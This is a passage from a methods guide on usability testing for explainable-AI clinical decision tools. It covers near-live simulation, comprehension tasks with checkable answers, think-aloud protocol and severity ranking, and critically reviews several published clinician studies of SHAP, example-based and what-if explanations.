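When clinicians record a decision before seeing the AI output, researchers can more easily tell whether the clinicians followed the AI or already agreed with it. Some teams also show the prediction before its explanation, as Anjara and colleagues did with oncologists.

### Near-live simulation

With a written vignette, a clinician gets all the facts at once, in a quiet room, and the researcher usually decides when the tool appears. Near-live simulation is closer to real practice because the clinician uses the tool while conducting a consultation with a simulated patient.

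Li, Kannry and colleagues (2012), in *Integrating usability testing and think-aloud protocol analysis with "near-live" clinical simulations*, tested a tool that built simple prediction rules into primary care providers' electronic records. They tested it in two phases. In the first, eight providers thought aloud while working through scripted scenarios, and over 90% of the issues they raised concerned navigation and workflow. In the near-live phase, eight providers responded to video clips of trained actors playing patients. The simulated visits lasted about 12 minutes, and providers spent roughly a minute and a half of that time (12.2%) on the tool. They accepted it 82% of the times it was offered but completed all its steps in only 53% of cases.

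For a designer, the most useful result is probably that in 71% of cases the prediction rule became active only after half the visit was over. By then a doctor may well have formed an opinion, so advice meant to shape it would come too late. The scripted scenarios could not have shown when providers would reach the tool on their own.

Richardson, Mishuris and colleagues (2017), in *"Think aloud" and "Near live" usability testing*, compared written cases with mock patients in tests with 12 primary care providers. The two methods gave similar results on visibility, navigation and how understandable the content was, but differed on whether the tool was useful. Providers working with a mock patient found the automatic order sets less helpful because these did not cover everything the visit required. Written cases may therefore be good enough for finding a confusing label, but they can make a tool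 seem more useful than it is.

Neither study tested explanations from a machine-learning model. *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system*, a Swedish study of an AI tool for detecting melanoma, comes closer. Fifteen primary care physicians examined a simulated patient in their usual way and decided when to use the device. They thought aloud only while using it, so they did not have to comment on the tool while taking the patient's history.

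Simulation can also stage emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. *How to co-design a prototype of a clinical practice tool* gives this as a key advantage and describes simulations with 52 maternity staff from five British hospital units. The main drawback is the time simulation takes. At 12 minutes a patient, a 45-minute session fits three cases, whereas Festor and colleagues planned six at about seven minutes each. A reasonable plan is to fix the chart with written cases first, then run a few near-live sessions to see when clinicians open it and whether they finish reading it. Richardson, Feldstein and colleagues (2019) tested during real visits in *Live Usability Testing of Two Complex Clinical Decision Support Tools*. This is more realistic still, but it would be unethical to deliberately show clinicians a wrong prediction for a real patient.

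### Writing tasks with checkable answers

Asking "is this clear?" measures whether people feel they understand. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, calls this subjective understanding. Measuring objective understanding requires a task that tests it. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that self-reports overestimate comprehension. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, reaches the same conclusion but cites only two studies for it.

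Clinicians can rate a prototype highly and still find parts of it unclear. In Arun and colleagues' study, ophthalmologists rated the prototype on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire that scores perceived usability from 0 to 100. The average was 82.5, which the paper calls excellent. The doctor who gave the highest score, 90, also asked where the fluid shown on the screen was being measured and wanted a legend for the overlay.

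"Which factor mattered most for this patient?" is a better question because it has an answer the team can check. But a physician might name the factor he or she considers most important medically, so a clearer version is "According to the model, which factor raised this patient's predicted risk the most?" For the 71-year-old woman, the answer is breathing rate, at +11 points. Across all patients, the top factor is oxygen saturation, so a participant who reads the global chart by mistake will give that answer, and the team will know why. If the same factor topped both charts, a correct answer would not show which chart the participant had used.

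Good wrong answers for a task are based on known misreadings of the explanation. Suppose the task is "If her breathing rate were 18 and nothing else changed, would there still be an alert?" The model would predict 17%, which is below the 20% threshold, so the answer is no. But a participant who subtracts the 11 points for breathing rate from 32% gets 21% and answers yes, mistaking the SHAP value for the amount the prediction would change. As *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) explains, SHAP values give that change exactly only in additive models, where the effects of the inputs add up. The paper also describes a doctor who assumes that similar patients must have similar SHAP values, which would make a good true-or-false question.

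Another task could be to judge whether a drug that slows her breathing would make her less likely to need intensive care. The right answer is "I cannot tell from this screen", because SHAP values describe associations in the model, not causes. Every question should include that option, both for cases like this and to discourage guessing. With five bars on the chart, one guess in five would be right, so it also helps to ask participants to point to where they found the answer.

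Task wording should not copy the labels on the screen. A nurse can follow "Open the Feature Contributions tab" just by reading the labels, so "find out why the score is high" is a better test of whether the nurse can find the explanation. Participants should make clinical decisions before they answer comprehension questions, because the questions draw attention to a chart they might otherwise have ignored. Sivaraman and colleagues asked physicians to prepare a treatment recommendation for morning rounds and to use the AI however they liked, so the researchers could see which parts of the display the physicians used in their decisions.

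In a usability study, the team should record participants' wrong answers and save corrections for the end, because the wrong answers are the findings. Studies with other aims may need to correct them sooner. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) showed six clinicians a ten-minute video and then tested them on how to read SHAP bar charts. The researchers explained any wrong answers before the main task, comparing two models, because they needed participants who could read the charts.

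### A worked example from the University of Tartu

An October 2026 study by Barbu and colleagues shows how much depends on these choices. It compared a chat assistant with a dashboard for explaining heart disease predictions. Both used the same classifier, a small decision tree trained on records from the Cleveland Clinic, and the same explanation methods (SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if analysis). In the chat, a language model interpreted the user's question and chose which function to run. The software then displayed the results through fixed templates without passing them to the language model, so the model could not misreport them.

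Each of the five participants whose answers counted did six tasks on each interface. The researchers counterbalanced the order, with some people starting with the chat and others with the dashboard, so that practice would not always favor the same interface.

| Task | Chat assistant | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the model (chat) or the dataset (dashboard) | 4 described the classifier, 1 named the language model | 2 described the dataset, 1 gave a fragment, 2 could not find it |
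| Give a patient's prediction | 5 correct | 5 correct |
| Name the factor that contributed most to it | 4 gave the patient's own top factor | 5 gave the top global factor |
| Say whether that factor is meaningful | Opinion | Opinion |
| Say what happens if one factor changes | 5 correct | 5 correct |
| Find another change that alters the prediction | 5 gave a substantive answer | 4 gave a substantive answer, 1 gave up |

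The third task produced the clearest contrast. Barbu and colleagues attribute it to the layout, since the chat answered about the patient under discussion while the dashboard put global and local charts side by side. This is plausible, but the two tasks used different patients, number 39 in the chat and number 55 on the dashboard. The paper reports that resting blood pressure was patient 39's top factor but doesn't report patient 55's. All five participants answered "thal", which the paper describes as thalassemia status. This factor ranked first globally, and if it also ranked first for patient 55, their answer was correct.

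Two of their comments make this plausible. One participant wrote, "Thalassemia? Or average of population? That's unclear for me." Another answered "thal = 3.0" and added that the population average should probably not count because it was the starting point. Since a single patient's SHAP chart starts from that average, these two may have been reading the correct chart. If so, their difficulty was that the starting point looked like one of the factors, and a clearer label might solve it without changing the layout.

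Counterbalancing the order could not fix this, because each patient always appeared on the same interface. Half the participants should have seen patient 39 on the dashboard and patient 55 in the chat. Two orders and two ways of assigning the patients make four combinations, so the number of participants should be a multiple of four. Each patient's top factor should also differ from the global one.

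The first task also differed between the two interfaces, since it was about the model in the chat and about the dataset in the dashboard. In the chat, one participant identified the model as "gemini 3.1 flash lite", the language model that ran the conversation, instead of the decision tree that made the predictions. This confusion is serious because someone who credits the language model with the prediction has no basis for judging its reliability. The mistake was easy to make because the chat screen let users choose between language models but didn't show the decision tree. The study can't show whether the dashboard prevents the same mistake, because the dashboard task didn't test it.

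A participant who worked in primary care in Estonia found two problems that comprehension questions would not have revealed. The classifier uses the number of major heart vessels visible on fluoroscopy, an X-ray technique, and family doctors there do not have that result. Cholesterol was also shown in mg/dL, but Estonian doctors use mmol/L, so they would have to convert a value of 240 to about 6.2 to interpret it. A case built from a local patient's record would have exposed both problems before the study began.

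The abstract mentions practising clinicians, but the paper never gives their number. The participant list includes a radiotherapist among the students, but the paper later describes the radiotherapy participant as a master's student. Only the primary care worker's comments clearly come from current practice. The median participant rated the chat two points higher out of five than the other interface on ease of use, clarity and self-reported understanding. The person with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces the same on every item. All three interviewees wanted the two combined.

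None of the six tasks required participants to judge whether a prediction was right, although the classifier was wrong for about 12 of the 60 patients in its test set. The study therefore could not detect over-reliance with either interface.

Participants filled in the online forms unsupervised. This allowed bad-faith answers, which led the researchers to exclude five of the ten participants. It also meant that nobody saw which chart the other five were looking at when they answered "thal", which a screen recording would have shown.

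## Running a think-aloud session

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking while they work on a task, so the moderator may hear a misreading as it happens. A screen recording could not have shown what the Tartu participants took the bars to mean when they answered "thal". The result depends heavily on what the moderator asks. A nurse who only voices her thoughts will probably handle a case much as she would in silence. If she has to justify each step, she may study the explanation more closely than she would on the ward, and the team will then be observing behavior that its own questions caused.

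### Which reports leave thinking unchanged

The think-aloud method is based on a theory that Ericsson and Simon set out in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can directly report only what they are attending to, which they hold briefly in short-term memory. They sorted verbal reports into three levels by how much extra mental work each takes.

A Level 1 report repeats something already in words, as when a nurse reads a patient's breathing rate and says "twenty-six". At Level 2, she puts something nonverbal into words, as when she looks at a chart and says "that top bar's much longer than the others". This slows her down slightly but brings nothing new to mind. A Level 3 report requires information she would not otherwise attend to, such as a reason or a general description of how she works. Asking her for only one kind of thought also leads to Level 3 reports, because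 she then has to check every thought against the request.

According to the theory, the first two levels leave the course of thinking unchanged, while the third can alter it. Suppose the nurse accepts the 32% risk because it fits her impression of the patient, without looking at the chart. When the moderator asks why she trusts the score, she looks at the chart, sees that breathing rate has the longest bar, and gives that as her reason. Anyone reading the transcript would think she had used the explanation. She will probably also look at the chart for the next patient, since the question implied that it mattered.

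People may not know the reasons for their actions. Ericsson and Simon cite experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which participants were no better than outside observers at identifying what had influenced their behavior. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), they add that people who explain themselves to a listener tend to choose more orderly strategies, which mostly improves their performance. That is good for students, but in a usability study it could hide over-reliance, because a physician who has to explain every step may catch an AI error that he would miss at work.

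### The session step by step

A team can put the theory into practice like this:

1. Explain that the study tests the display, not the clinician. Ask the participant to work on the case as usual and say whatever comes to mind, without explaining it to anyone.
2. Practice on an unrelated task. Ericsson and Simon suggest multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Someone who is thinking aloud will say things like "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "seven twenty", which are steps in the calculation (4 × 36 = 144 and 20 × 36 = 720). Someone who says "I start with the units because that's easier" is explaining, and the moderator should point out the difference.
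3. Hand over the first case, sit out of the participant's line of sight and keep quiet.
4. If the participant falls silent for a while, perhaps 15 to 30 seconds, say "keep talking" and nothing more.
5. If the participant asks what something on the screen means, write the question down, because it is a finding. Ask them to carry on as they would if they were alone, and answer it at the end.
6. Record the sound and the screen together, including the pointer. Otherwise nobody will know later which bar "this one" was.
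7. Debrief after the last case. Start by replaying moments when the participant hesitated or changed their mind, and ask what they remember thinking. Comprehension questions come next, then reasons and opinions. Corrections come last.

The hardest part for most moderators is not asking the questions that occur to them.

| Tempting question during a case | What is wrong with it | What to do instead |
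|---|---|---|
| "Why did you ignore the alert?" | It asks for a reason and implies a mistake | Replay the moment in the debriefing |
| "Did you notice the second screen?" | It tells the participant that there is one | Note that they never opened it |
| "Is this chart clear?" | It turns a user into a reviewer | Set a comprehension question for the end |
| "So breathing rate matters most?" | It supplies the answer | Wait for the participant to name a factor |

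A "yes" to the last question would be weak evidence that the participant had read the chart, because people can agree without reading it. A nurse who mentions the breathing-rate bar unprompted has almost certainly looked at it.

*Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry*, an international survey, found that most usability professionals question participants during the session, ask for particular kinds of content and skip the practice task. They have reason to, since a designer who wants to fix a confusing chart needs to know why it confused people. Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, calls this looser form "relaxed" thinking aloud and distinguishes it from the "classic" form that Ericsson and Simon recommend. A team can get most of the benefit of both by using the classic form during the cases and the relaxed form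 in the debriefing.

Even strict instructions don't fully keep participants from explaining and commenting. In four studies that set out to use the classic form, explanations and accounts of problems still made up 14% to 34% of what people said during the tasks. Participants who know the researchers want to improve a product will naturally offer opinions about it. The moderator doesn't need to stop this, but the team should not mistake these remarks for a record of how participants reached a decision.

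### Whether thinking aloud changes performance

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, tested the theory by combining 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who did it in silence. For plain thinking aloud, the correlation with performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than the silent groups. All forms of reporting tended to lengthen tasks.

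Ericsson was testing his own theory, but Hertzum's review provides a separate check. It covers 29 usability studies that compared thinking aloud during a task with doing the task silently and reporting afterwards. Across 16 comparisons with 520 users, the silent groups' success rate was 1.04 times that of the people who thought aloud (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.15). But thinking aloud lengthened the tasks by 0.43 standard deviations, so a team should not use times from think-aloud sessions to estimate how long a display would take on a ward.

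Despite these averages, talking may still interfere with some tasks. Hertzum mentions individual studies in which even classic thinking aloud impaired performance on spatial tasks and changed how people braked while driving. Fox and colleagues found no effect on accuracy after accounting for whether a task was mainly visual, which is reassuring for displays that highlight part of an X-ray. But the usability studies mostly tested websites, games and office software, and success is a coarse measure. Two physicians can prescribe the same treatment when only one has read the explanation, so talking could change how they use the explanation without changing the success rate.

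### Reporting during the task or afterwards

In a retrospective session, the participant works in silence and then describes what they were thinking, usually while watching a recording. Talking cannot disturb the task because the participant has already finished it. The main drawback is that sessions take longer, so a clinician who can spare 45 minutes will get through far fewer cases. In Peute and colleagues' study of a healthcare system, included in Hertzum's review, sessions averaged 50 minutes when participants thought aloud during the tasks and 87 minutes when they did so afterwards.

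The extra time does not seem to uncover more usability problems, as the two methods revealed practically the same number per participant across 14 comparisons. What participants say may differ, though. In a study by McDonald and colleagues, 53% of participants' remarks during the task described what they were doing, and 14% explained something or described a problem. In remarks made after the task, these shares were 11% and 44%. Other studies found little or no such difference, so the pooled result is uncertain.

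Retrospective reports also depend on memory. Ericsson and Simon estimate that a person needs about 8 to 10 seconds of attention to store a new piece of information in long-term memory. A nurse who wonders for two seconds whether a bar means "abnormal" and then moves on may not remember the thought later. A recording helps by showing what was on the screen at the time. Guan and colleagues compared retrospective accounts with eye-tracking data and found that 88% of what people mentioned matched what they had looked at. Only 3% concerned parts of the screen outside the recorded sequence of eye movements. This is good evidence that people can retrace where they looked, but it doesn't show that they correctly remember how they interpreted what they saw.

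For most explanation displays, it is sensible to have clinicians think aloud during the cases and to replay a few moments of the session for them afterwards. The replay should wait until after the last case. In another study that Hertzum describes, users who reported after each task worked more slowly, made more errors and gave more explanations than users who reported after all the tasks. They may have begun preparing their accounts while they worked.

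### Thoughts that neither method reaches

An experienced intensive-care physician may look at a patient's vital signs and say "she's getting tired" without being able to list any steps in between. This kind of recognition leaves only its result in short-term memory. Other steps also become automatic with enough practice, which is why, as Ericsson and Simon point out, a novice can sometimes report what an expert cannot. Similarly, a red bar on a display could make a physician more concerned without producing any thought about the bar that he could report, during the task or afterwards. If the consultant in a study says much less than the residents, this does not show that the explanation affected her less.

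People tend to stop talking when a task becomes difficult, because they need their full attention for it. Silences in a recording may therefore show where the display causes the most trouble. Reminding participants to talk adds to the load, so a moderator who can see that someone is working hard should note the time and ask about it in the debriefing, although the participant will have forgotten some of their thoughts by then.

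A quiet session also lacks the time pressure of a ward. A nurse who studies a second-level explanation for three minutes in the session might never open it with four other patients waiting, and thinking aloud slows her down further. A silent, timed simulation or usage records from the ward can show whether she opens it, but afterwards she will probably remember little of what she thought in those few seconds. The team cannot simply have clinicians think aloud on a real ward round either, because, as Ericsson and Simon note, doctors who voiced every possible diagnosis would often frighten or confuse their patients.

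### Ten oncologists and a relapse score

Anjara and colleagues used think-aloud sessions to test a system that predicts whether early-stage lung cancer will return. The model drew on the records of 1,348 patients and was right for 68% of the 200 patients in its test set. The system gave example-based explanations, showing the current patient alongside two or three past patients who had influenced the prediction.

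The team invited 20 oncologists from one hospital in Madrid. Eleven agreed, and the researchers later excluded one who had helped develop the model. The sessions took place by video call and lasted 13 to 18 minutes. Participants first did two practice tasks. In one, they voiced the thoughts they had had that morning while choosing their shoes. The researchers then explained that "It is raining outside, so I should not wear white shoes" is a thought, whereas saying afterwards why one chose the brown pair is an analysis. This feedback is a good idea, but recalling an earlier choice is practice in retrospective reporting. Mental arithmetic would have been better practice for voicing thoughts as they occur.

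After a one-minute video about the system's aims, the oncologists saw a straightforward patient's score, a 61% risk of relapse, with no explanation. The researchers asked the oncologists what they were thinking, then added the explanation and asked again. They then showed a more complex patient with the score and explanation together. Showing the score first lets researchers distinguish problems with the prediction from problems with the explanation.

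In this case, the explanation caused most of the trouble. Some oncologists found the score clear, but others wanted more than a percentage before they would trust it. The example patients confused seven of the ten oncologists, and only three understood the idea behind them. Some thought the score was based only on the few patients on the screen. The display stated that the prediction drew on more than 1,000 patients, but one oncologist still asked whether the system had used "the 2 other patients here or a bigger group". The same oncologist rejected the prediction for the complex patient because the example patient had received different treatment and surgery. Another saw only information they had already entered in the record.

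Of the ten participants, five felt overwhelmed, four said something was missing, and four found the system useful in its current form. Six could not see it fitting into their working day, though four of those six said they would use it after changes. Three of the ten would recommend it to a colleague. Such statements are poor predictors of what people will use.

Several oncologists asked for a calculator that would show how the risk changes with different treatments, like a breast cancer tool they already knew. This is useful evidence that they need help choosing a treatment, but it is not yet a specification. A what-if display built on this model would not show what a treatment does, because doctors may have given each treatment to patients who were already more or less likely to relapse.

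The sessions also show how thinking aloud can turn into reviewing the interface. Ericsson and Simon consider undisturbed focus on a task perhaps the most important condition for the method. The prompts here asked the oncologists only what they were thinking. They didn't ask when the oncologists would next see the patient or whether they would change the treatment, so many answers were comments for the developers, such as that the idea was good but needed more information. The counts seem to come largely from yes-or-no questions at the end. Most participants also spoke English instead of Spanish, and the researchers recorded only sound, which makes it harder to connect a remark with a part of the screen.

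Anjara and colleagues conclude that the sessions produced more useful information than several months of gathering requirements from clinicians, but they did not count or rate the findings from each process. The two processes also differed in almost every respect. The earlier meetings and emails involved two oncologists and were mainly meant to list the features the system should include. The published list consists mostly of patient variables such as tumor stage and smoking history. The later sessions involved ten oncologists, who could react to a finished-looking screen. An ordinary interview about the same screen might have revealed the same confusion. To test the claim, the team would have to show one prototype to two similar groups, have one think aloud and interview the other, and then have developers rate the findings without knowing which group they came from.

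The oncologists raised needs that had not come up in the earlier process, including how the system should present its accuracy. The researchers report no retest of a revised version, so we don't know whether this led to a better display. Clinicians saw both the example-based explanation and a SHAP explanation in the final phase of the project, but the researchers don't report how the clinicians responded.

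### Twenty-five physicians and eight kinds of AI information

In their sepsis study, Sivaraman and colleagues gave physicians a decision to make, which brings the transcripts much closer to clinical reasoning. They also broke each interface down into pieces of information to find out how each piece affected physicians' thinking.

Of the eight kinds, two described the patient by showing what was typical or unusual compared with similar past patients. Two covered risk by showing how many of those past patients had died or needed vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and whether this differed between treatments. Another two showed how often clinicians chose a given treatment and whether they chose the same plan in more than 60% of similar cases. The last two were a treatment option that merely appeared on the screen and a plan presented as the best. Most of the seven interfaces combined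 several kinds, since a display can't show the risk under a treatment without naming the treatment.

In a video session of 30 to 45 minutes, each of the 25 physicians worked on four patients, three with a different AI interface each and one without AI. This gave 75 decisions with AI. Pairing every interface with every patient would have made 28 combinations, with fewer than three decisions each on average. The researchers therefore used a partly crossed design, in which each interface appeared with only two of the four patients. This made 14 combinations with five or six decisions each, enough to see whether a reaction recurred. But when two interfaces appeared with different patients, any difference in reactions could come from the patients.

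From the transcripts, which they coded for hypotheses, uncertainties and plans, the researchers identified eleven patterns of influence.

| Pattern | What happened |
|---|---|
| Considering alternatives | A treatment on the screen made the physician think about it |
| Inspiration | A surprising output started a new line of reasoning |
| Second-guessing | The physician doubted a plan, for instance because few others had chosen it |
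| Resolving contradictions | An unusual feature led to a closer look at conflicting signs |
| Uncertainty calibration | A moderate risk encouraged a small trial treatment to learn more |
| Confirmation | The AI matched an existing view and raised confidence |
| Acceptance | A physician without a plan adopted the AI's |
| Justified rejection | Disagreeing with the AI helped the physician find reasons for another plan |
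| Adaptation | The physician changed the timing or conditions of the AI's plan |
| Plan preference | Better outcomes or wider use decided between two plans |
| Acknowledging equipoise | A lack of difference reassured the physician that several plans were reasonable |

The clearest numbers come from the case of a man in his seventies who may have had too much fluid in his body. All the AI interfaces for him mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these interfaces, 12 considered starting diuretics, and nine of them did. Only one of the six physicians who saw no AI considered it. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The researchers also found this gap while searching for patterns in many places, so the effect is not established, but it is worth testing in a larger study.

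The physicians gave differing accounts of whether the AI had influenced them. The pattern appeared only when the researchers compared the decisions of physicians who had seen the option with the decisions of those who had not. This comparison is a practical way around the limits of self-report, and a small formative study can make a similar one by including one case without the explanation.

Information from an AI can also influence physicians who don't follow the AI. One interface flagged a history of heart valve disease in a woman in her sixties, although a recent scan had found no current problem. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for further evidence and decided that she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the AI would have suggested. None of the six who saw no AI gave her more than a liter. If the researchers had recorded only whether physicians agreed with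 the AI, they would have mistaken this influence for rejection.

Conversely, physicians can agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it. All six physicians who saw a recommendation to take the man off his second vasopressor accepted it, but most participants favored this anyway. The list of typical features did not visibly influence anyone. Physicians were mainly interested in what was unusual about a patient, and some wanted to see it only after they had formed their own impression. They also found AI more useful where practice varies, such as in how much fluid to give, than where they already have a protocol to follow.

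Unlike in classic thinking aloud, the moderator asked physicians to "explain to me how you are reasoning", as if to a trainee shadowing them, and gave them no practice task. According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, explaining could make their reasoning more thorough than usual. The instruction alone cannot account for the difference over diuretics, because the physicians without AI received it too. But elaborate responses such as inspiration and justified rejection may well be rarer on a busy ward, where nobody is waiting for an explanation. The moderator also told participants that expert clinicians had validated the model and that its information was "generally accurate", which may have made them more willing to go along with it.

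## Turning recordings into a ranked list of problems

Five think-aloud sessions with the risk display can produce four hours of video and dozens of remarks, hesitations and wrong answers. The designer needs a short list of what went wrong, why it probably happened and what to deal with first. Two analysts can watch the same recordings and write quite different lists, so they should document each step for someone else to check.

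### From a remark to a problem

The analyst first cuts each recording into segments about one thing and notes the time and what was on the screen. In one segment, a nurse looks at the red bar for age, says "something's off there", opens the patient's record and searches it for 20 seconds. Her words are vague, but the search suggests that she took red to mean an abnormal result.

The next step is coding, which means attaching short labels to segments so that related ones can be found together. *Combining theory and usability testing to inform optimization and implementation*, a study of an online depression tool in primary care, used categories such as workflow, content, understandability, visibility and navigation, and a segment could have several. These categories are good for sorting but too broad to act on, so a study of an explanation interface also needs narrower codes, such as "reads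 color as abnormal" or "takes a contribution for a cause".

Analysts need to code errors and hesitations as well as speech. Effortmark's *Teaching beginners to find usability problems* describes a one-page tool by Skov and Stage that lists four signs of trouble: the user slows down, doesn't understand, gets frustrated or needs the moderator's help. A physician who confidently misreads a chart may show only a lack of understanding, and only if a task or remark reveals it.

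Merging duplicates shortens the list considerably. In *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?*, Sauro, Atkins and Lewis had four researchers review 24 videos of people looking for a flight. The researchers wrote down 99 issues. Five repeated something already on the same researcher's list, and 36 were suggestions or observations that did not describe a problem. Merging duplicates across researchers reduced the remaining 58 problems to 29.

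But similar complaints can have different causes. Suppose two nurses object that the bars on the 71-year-old woman's chart do not add up to 32. One gets 24 because the chart leaves out the ward average of 8%. The other gets 28 because she also missed the minus sign on heart rate. If the analyst merges the two complaints into "bars don't add up", the designer may add the average and leave the minus sign as it is.

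*Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* (Capra, 2006) presents ten guidelines for describing usability problems, developed with the help of usability practitioners. They include giving supporting data, the cause, the user's actions and the severity. An entry for the red bar might read: "Three of five nurses took the red bar for age to mean an abnormal result. Two spent 20 and 35 seconds searching the record for one. The likely cause is that the hospital's record system shows abnormal results in red." The first two sentences report what happened, and the third is a hypothesis the team can check. The analyst should record solutions such as "Make the bars blue" separately, because a solution alone does not explain what went wrong.

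### Thematic analysis and problem extraction

Thematic analysis groups remarks by shared meaning to describe how people view something. In *Usability Testing of an Explainable AI-enhanced Tool for Clinical Decision Support*, Kibria, Kucirka and Mostafa (2025) applied it to remarks from 20 US doctors, nurses and midwives who thought aloud while using a tool that predicts postpartum depression and explains each prediction with SHAP. The four themes were understandability, trust, usability and usefulness.

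One participant worried that algorithms learn from human data to make biased decisions. The researchers coded this as concern about algorithm bias, then as perceived risk of biased decisions, and finally as "trust". That is a reasonable way to describe what clinicians care about, but the label "trust" doesn't give a developer a specific problem to fix.

The transcripts also contain remarks that a developer could use. The tool's gauge shows risk in green up to 50%, in orange up to 70% and in red above that. One participant feared that an early-career clinician would wrongly decide orange was "totally fine". Another wanted a button leading to the next screen. Several asked what to do about a high score. The thematic analysis groups these remarks under understandability, usability and usefulness. Problem extraction would list each problem separately, with the number of people affected and the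 possible harm.

Counting themes can also mislead when participants do different things at each stage of a study. Kibria and colleagues found that trust accounted for 21 of 41 coded mentions before participants used the tool and 13 of 68 during use, and they conclude that using it reduced skepticism. The change in task may also explain the drop, because people tend to talk about what is in front of them. Participants first answered a question about what developers should prioritize, and later entered data and read charts.

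### Rating severity

Princeton University's *Heuristic Evaluation Handout*, adapted from Jakob Nielsen's advice, bases the severity of a usability problem on its frequency, impact and persistence. It defines impact as how hard the problem is for users to overcome. In a clinical tool, potential harm to the patient matters more.

| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Few users or unusual cases | Some users | Most users |
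| Consequence for the patient | None; the clinician loses a few seconds | A delay or needless test that a colleague would probably catch | Wrong or late treatment that could cause serious harm |
| Persistence | Disappears once the user knows about it | Returns, but users find a way around it | Returns every time, or the user never notices the mistake |

It is better to sort problems by consequence first, then use frequency and persistence to order them within each level. Scoring frequency, consequence and persistence from 1 to 3 and multiplying them can give a minor inconvenience the same score as a dangerous error. If all five nurses need an extra click to open the chart every time, the problem scores 3 × 1 × 3 = 9. If one nurse sees the AI's score fall after an opioid, concludes that the patient is improving and does not call a doctor, the problem scores 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, with the 3 for persistence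 because she has no way of noticing her mistake.

The nurse's error belongs at the top of the list even if it is rare. If staff open the display 10,000 times a year, the extra five-second click takes up about 14 hours of their time, while an error that delays a call for help once in every 1,000 viewings affects ten patients.

Frequencies from five people are also very imprecise. If one participant in five has a problem, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who have it runs from under 1% to 72%. If all five have it, the interval runs from 48% to 100%. These intervals overlap, so the first problem might be the more common one. Five sessions usually miss a rare problem, so one that did turn up may well be more common than it looks.

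Clinicians who did not design the display should rate the consequences of each problem. The number of analysts who noticed a problem is a poor substitute, since it correlated only weakly with ratings of impact and persistence in *Problem Prioritization in Usability Evaluation*. The same paper found that fixing problems cost more than finding them, so the people who will fix them need to find the severity ratings convincing.

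### Four layers of cause

A problem that appears on the screen may have started elsewhere. The team can sort causes into four layers to see who has to work on each one.

| Layer | Sign that the cause lies here | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and display | The same numbers would make sense with another label or chart | Designer |
| Explanation method | Users read the explanation correctly, but it is implausible or leaves out what they need | Developer of the explanation |
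| Model and data | The prediction ignores or distorts something clinically important | Modeling team |
| Clinical workflow | The output reaches the wrong person, comes too late or takes too long to use | Clinical managers and the designer |

Teams often cannot tell from recordings alone which layer caused a problem. The color bands in the depression tool look like a display problem, but the percentages could be wrong too, and new color bands would not fix them. The tool's developers balanced the training data, making women with and without depression about equally common in it. A model trained this way usually overstates the risk unless someone corrects for it. To check the percentages, the team has to compare predicted risks with actual outcomes.

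### The cardiovascular study as a worked example

For *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), Haas, Högemann and Thomas interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that predicts decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, from seven blood values. Everyone saw the same patient's prediction explained in three ways: SHAP bars, a table of three what-if scenarios, and a rule with two blood values that placed the risk between 67% and 100%. The interviewers briefly introduced each explanation, then asked about seven topics, including comprehension, completeness and trust. Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first.

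The paper reports each result as two numbers, the coded mentions and the people who made them, so "18|14" for positive remarks about comprehension of SHAP means 18 mentions from 14 people. The distinction matters for the usefulness of the what-if table, where nine of the 21 mentions were negative but came from only five people. The paper mistakenly states that six respondents criticized the rule's level of detail and eleven its completeness. Those figures count mentions, and the table of results gives five and ten people.

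The counts also show that positive remarks are weak evidence of understanding. Fourteen of the 15 participants made positive remarks about comprehension of SHAP, but seven were confused about what its values meant, so at least six must be in both groups. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation cleared up the confusion, so the problem is common but not very persistent.

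Two other requests, for normal ranges and for trends, have no separate counts because the researchers coded such remarks under completeness, where SHAP received eight negative mentions from five people. One nurse wanted to see normal ranges. One cardiologist said that a steep rise can matter more than a single value, and another said that the change from the starting value shows who is at risk. These remarks show only that at least one person wanted ranges and at least two wanted trends.

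Changing the interface would fully meet only one of the two requests. A designer can print normal ranges beside the values and could also plot earlier results, but Haas and colleagues trained the model on individual laboratory results, so the prediction would still not reflect the rise. A doctor who saw the trend next to the score might wrongly assume that the score accounted for it.

The most serious problem is partly hidden among the positive remarks. One cardiologist warned that a doctor who saw hemoglobin change in the what-if table could wrongly order a transfusion. In heart failure, the extra fluid can make the patient worse. Only this participant mentioned a transfusion, but six people said the table could help them derive treatment steps, which the researchers counted in its favor. One thought it showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue". This is very close to the mistake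 the cardiologist feared, because the table shows what would change the prediction, not what would help the patient.

The same cardiologist objected that a sodium level of 155 would be "incompatible with life". Patients do survive that level, though it is dangerously high, so an analyst should check a remark like this before copying it into the list. The underlying problem is still real, because a method that searches for a lower predicted risk can propose values that no doctor would want.

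Sorted by consequence, a plausible list from this study would be:

| Problem | Evidence | Consequence | Persistence | Likely layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians take what-if scenarios as treatment advice | 1 warned of a wrong transfusion; 6 saw guidance on treatment | High | High | Explanation method |
| Clinicians read the three scenarios as one patient's results over time | 6 people | High, if the patient seems to be improving | Low once explained | Wording and display |
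| The prediction ignores trends | At least 2 people | Medium | High | Model and data |
| Normal ranges are missing | At least 1 person | Low | High | Wording and display |
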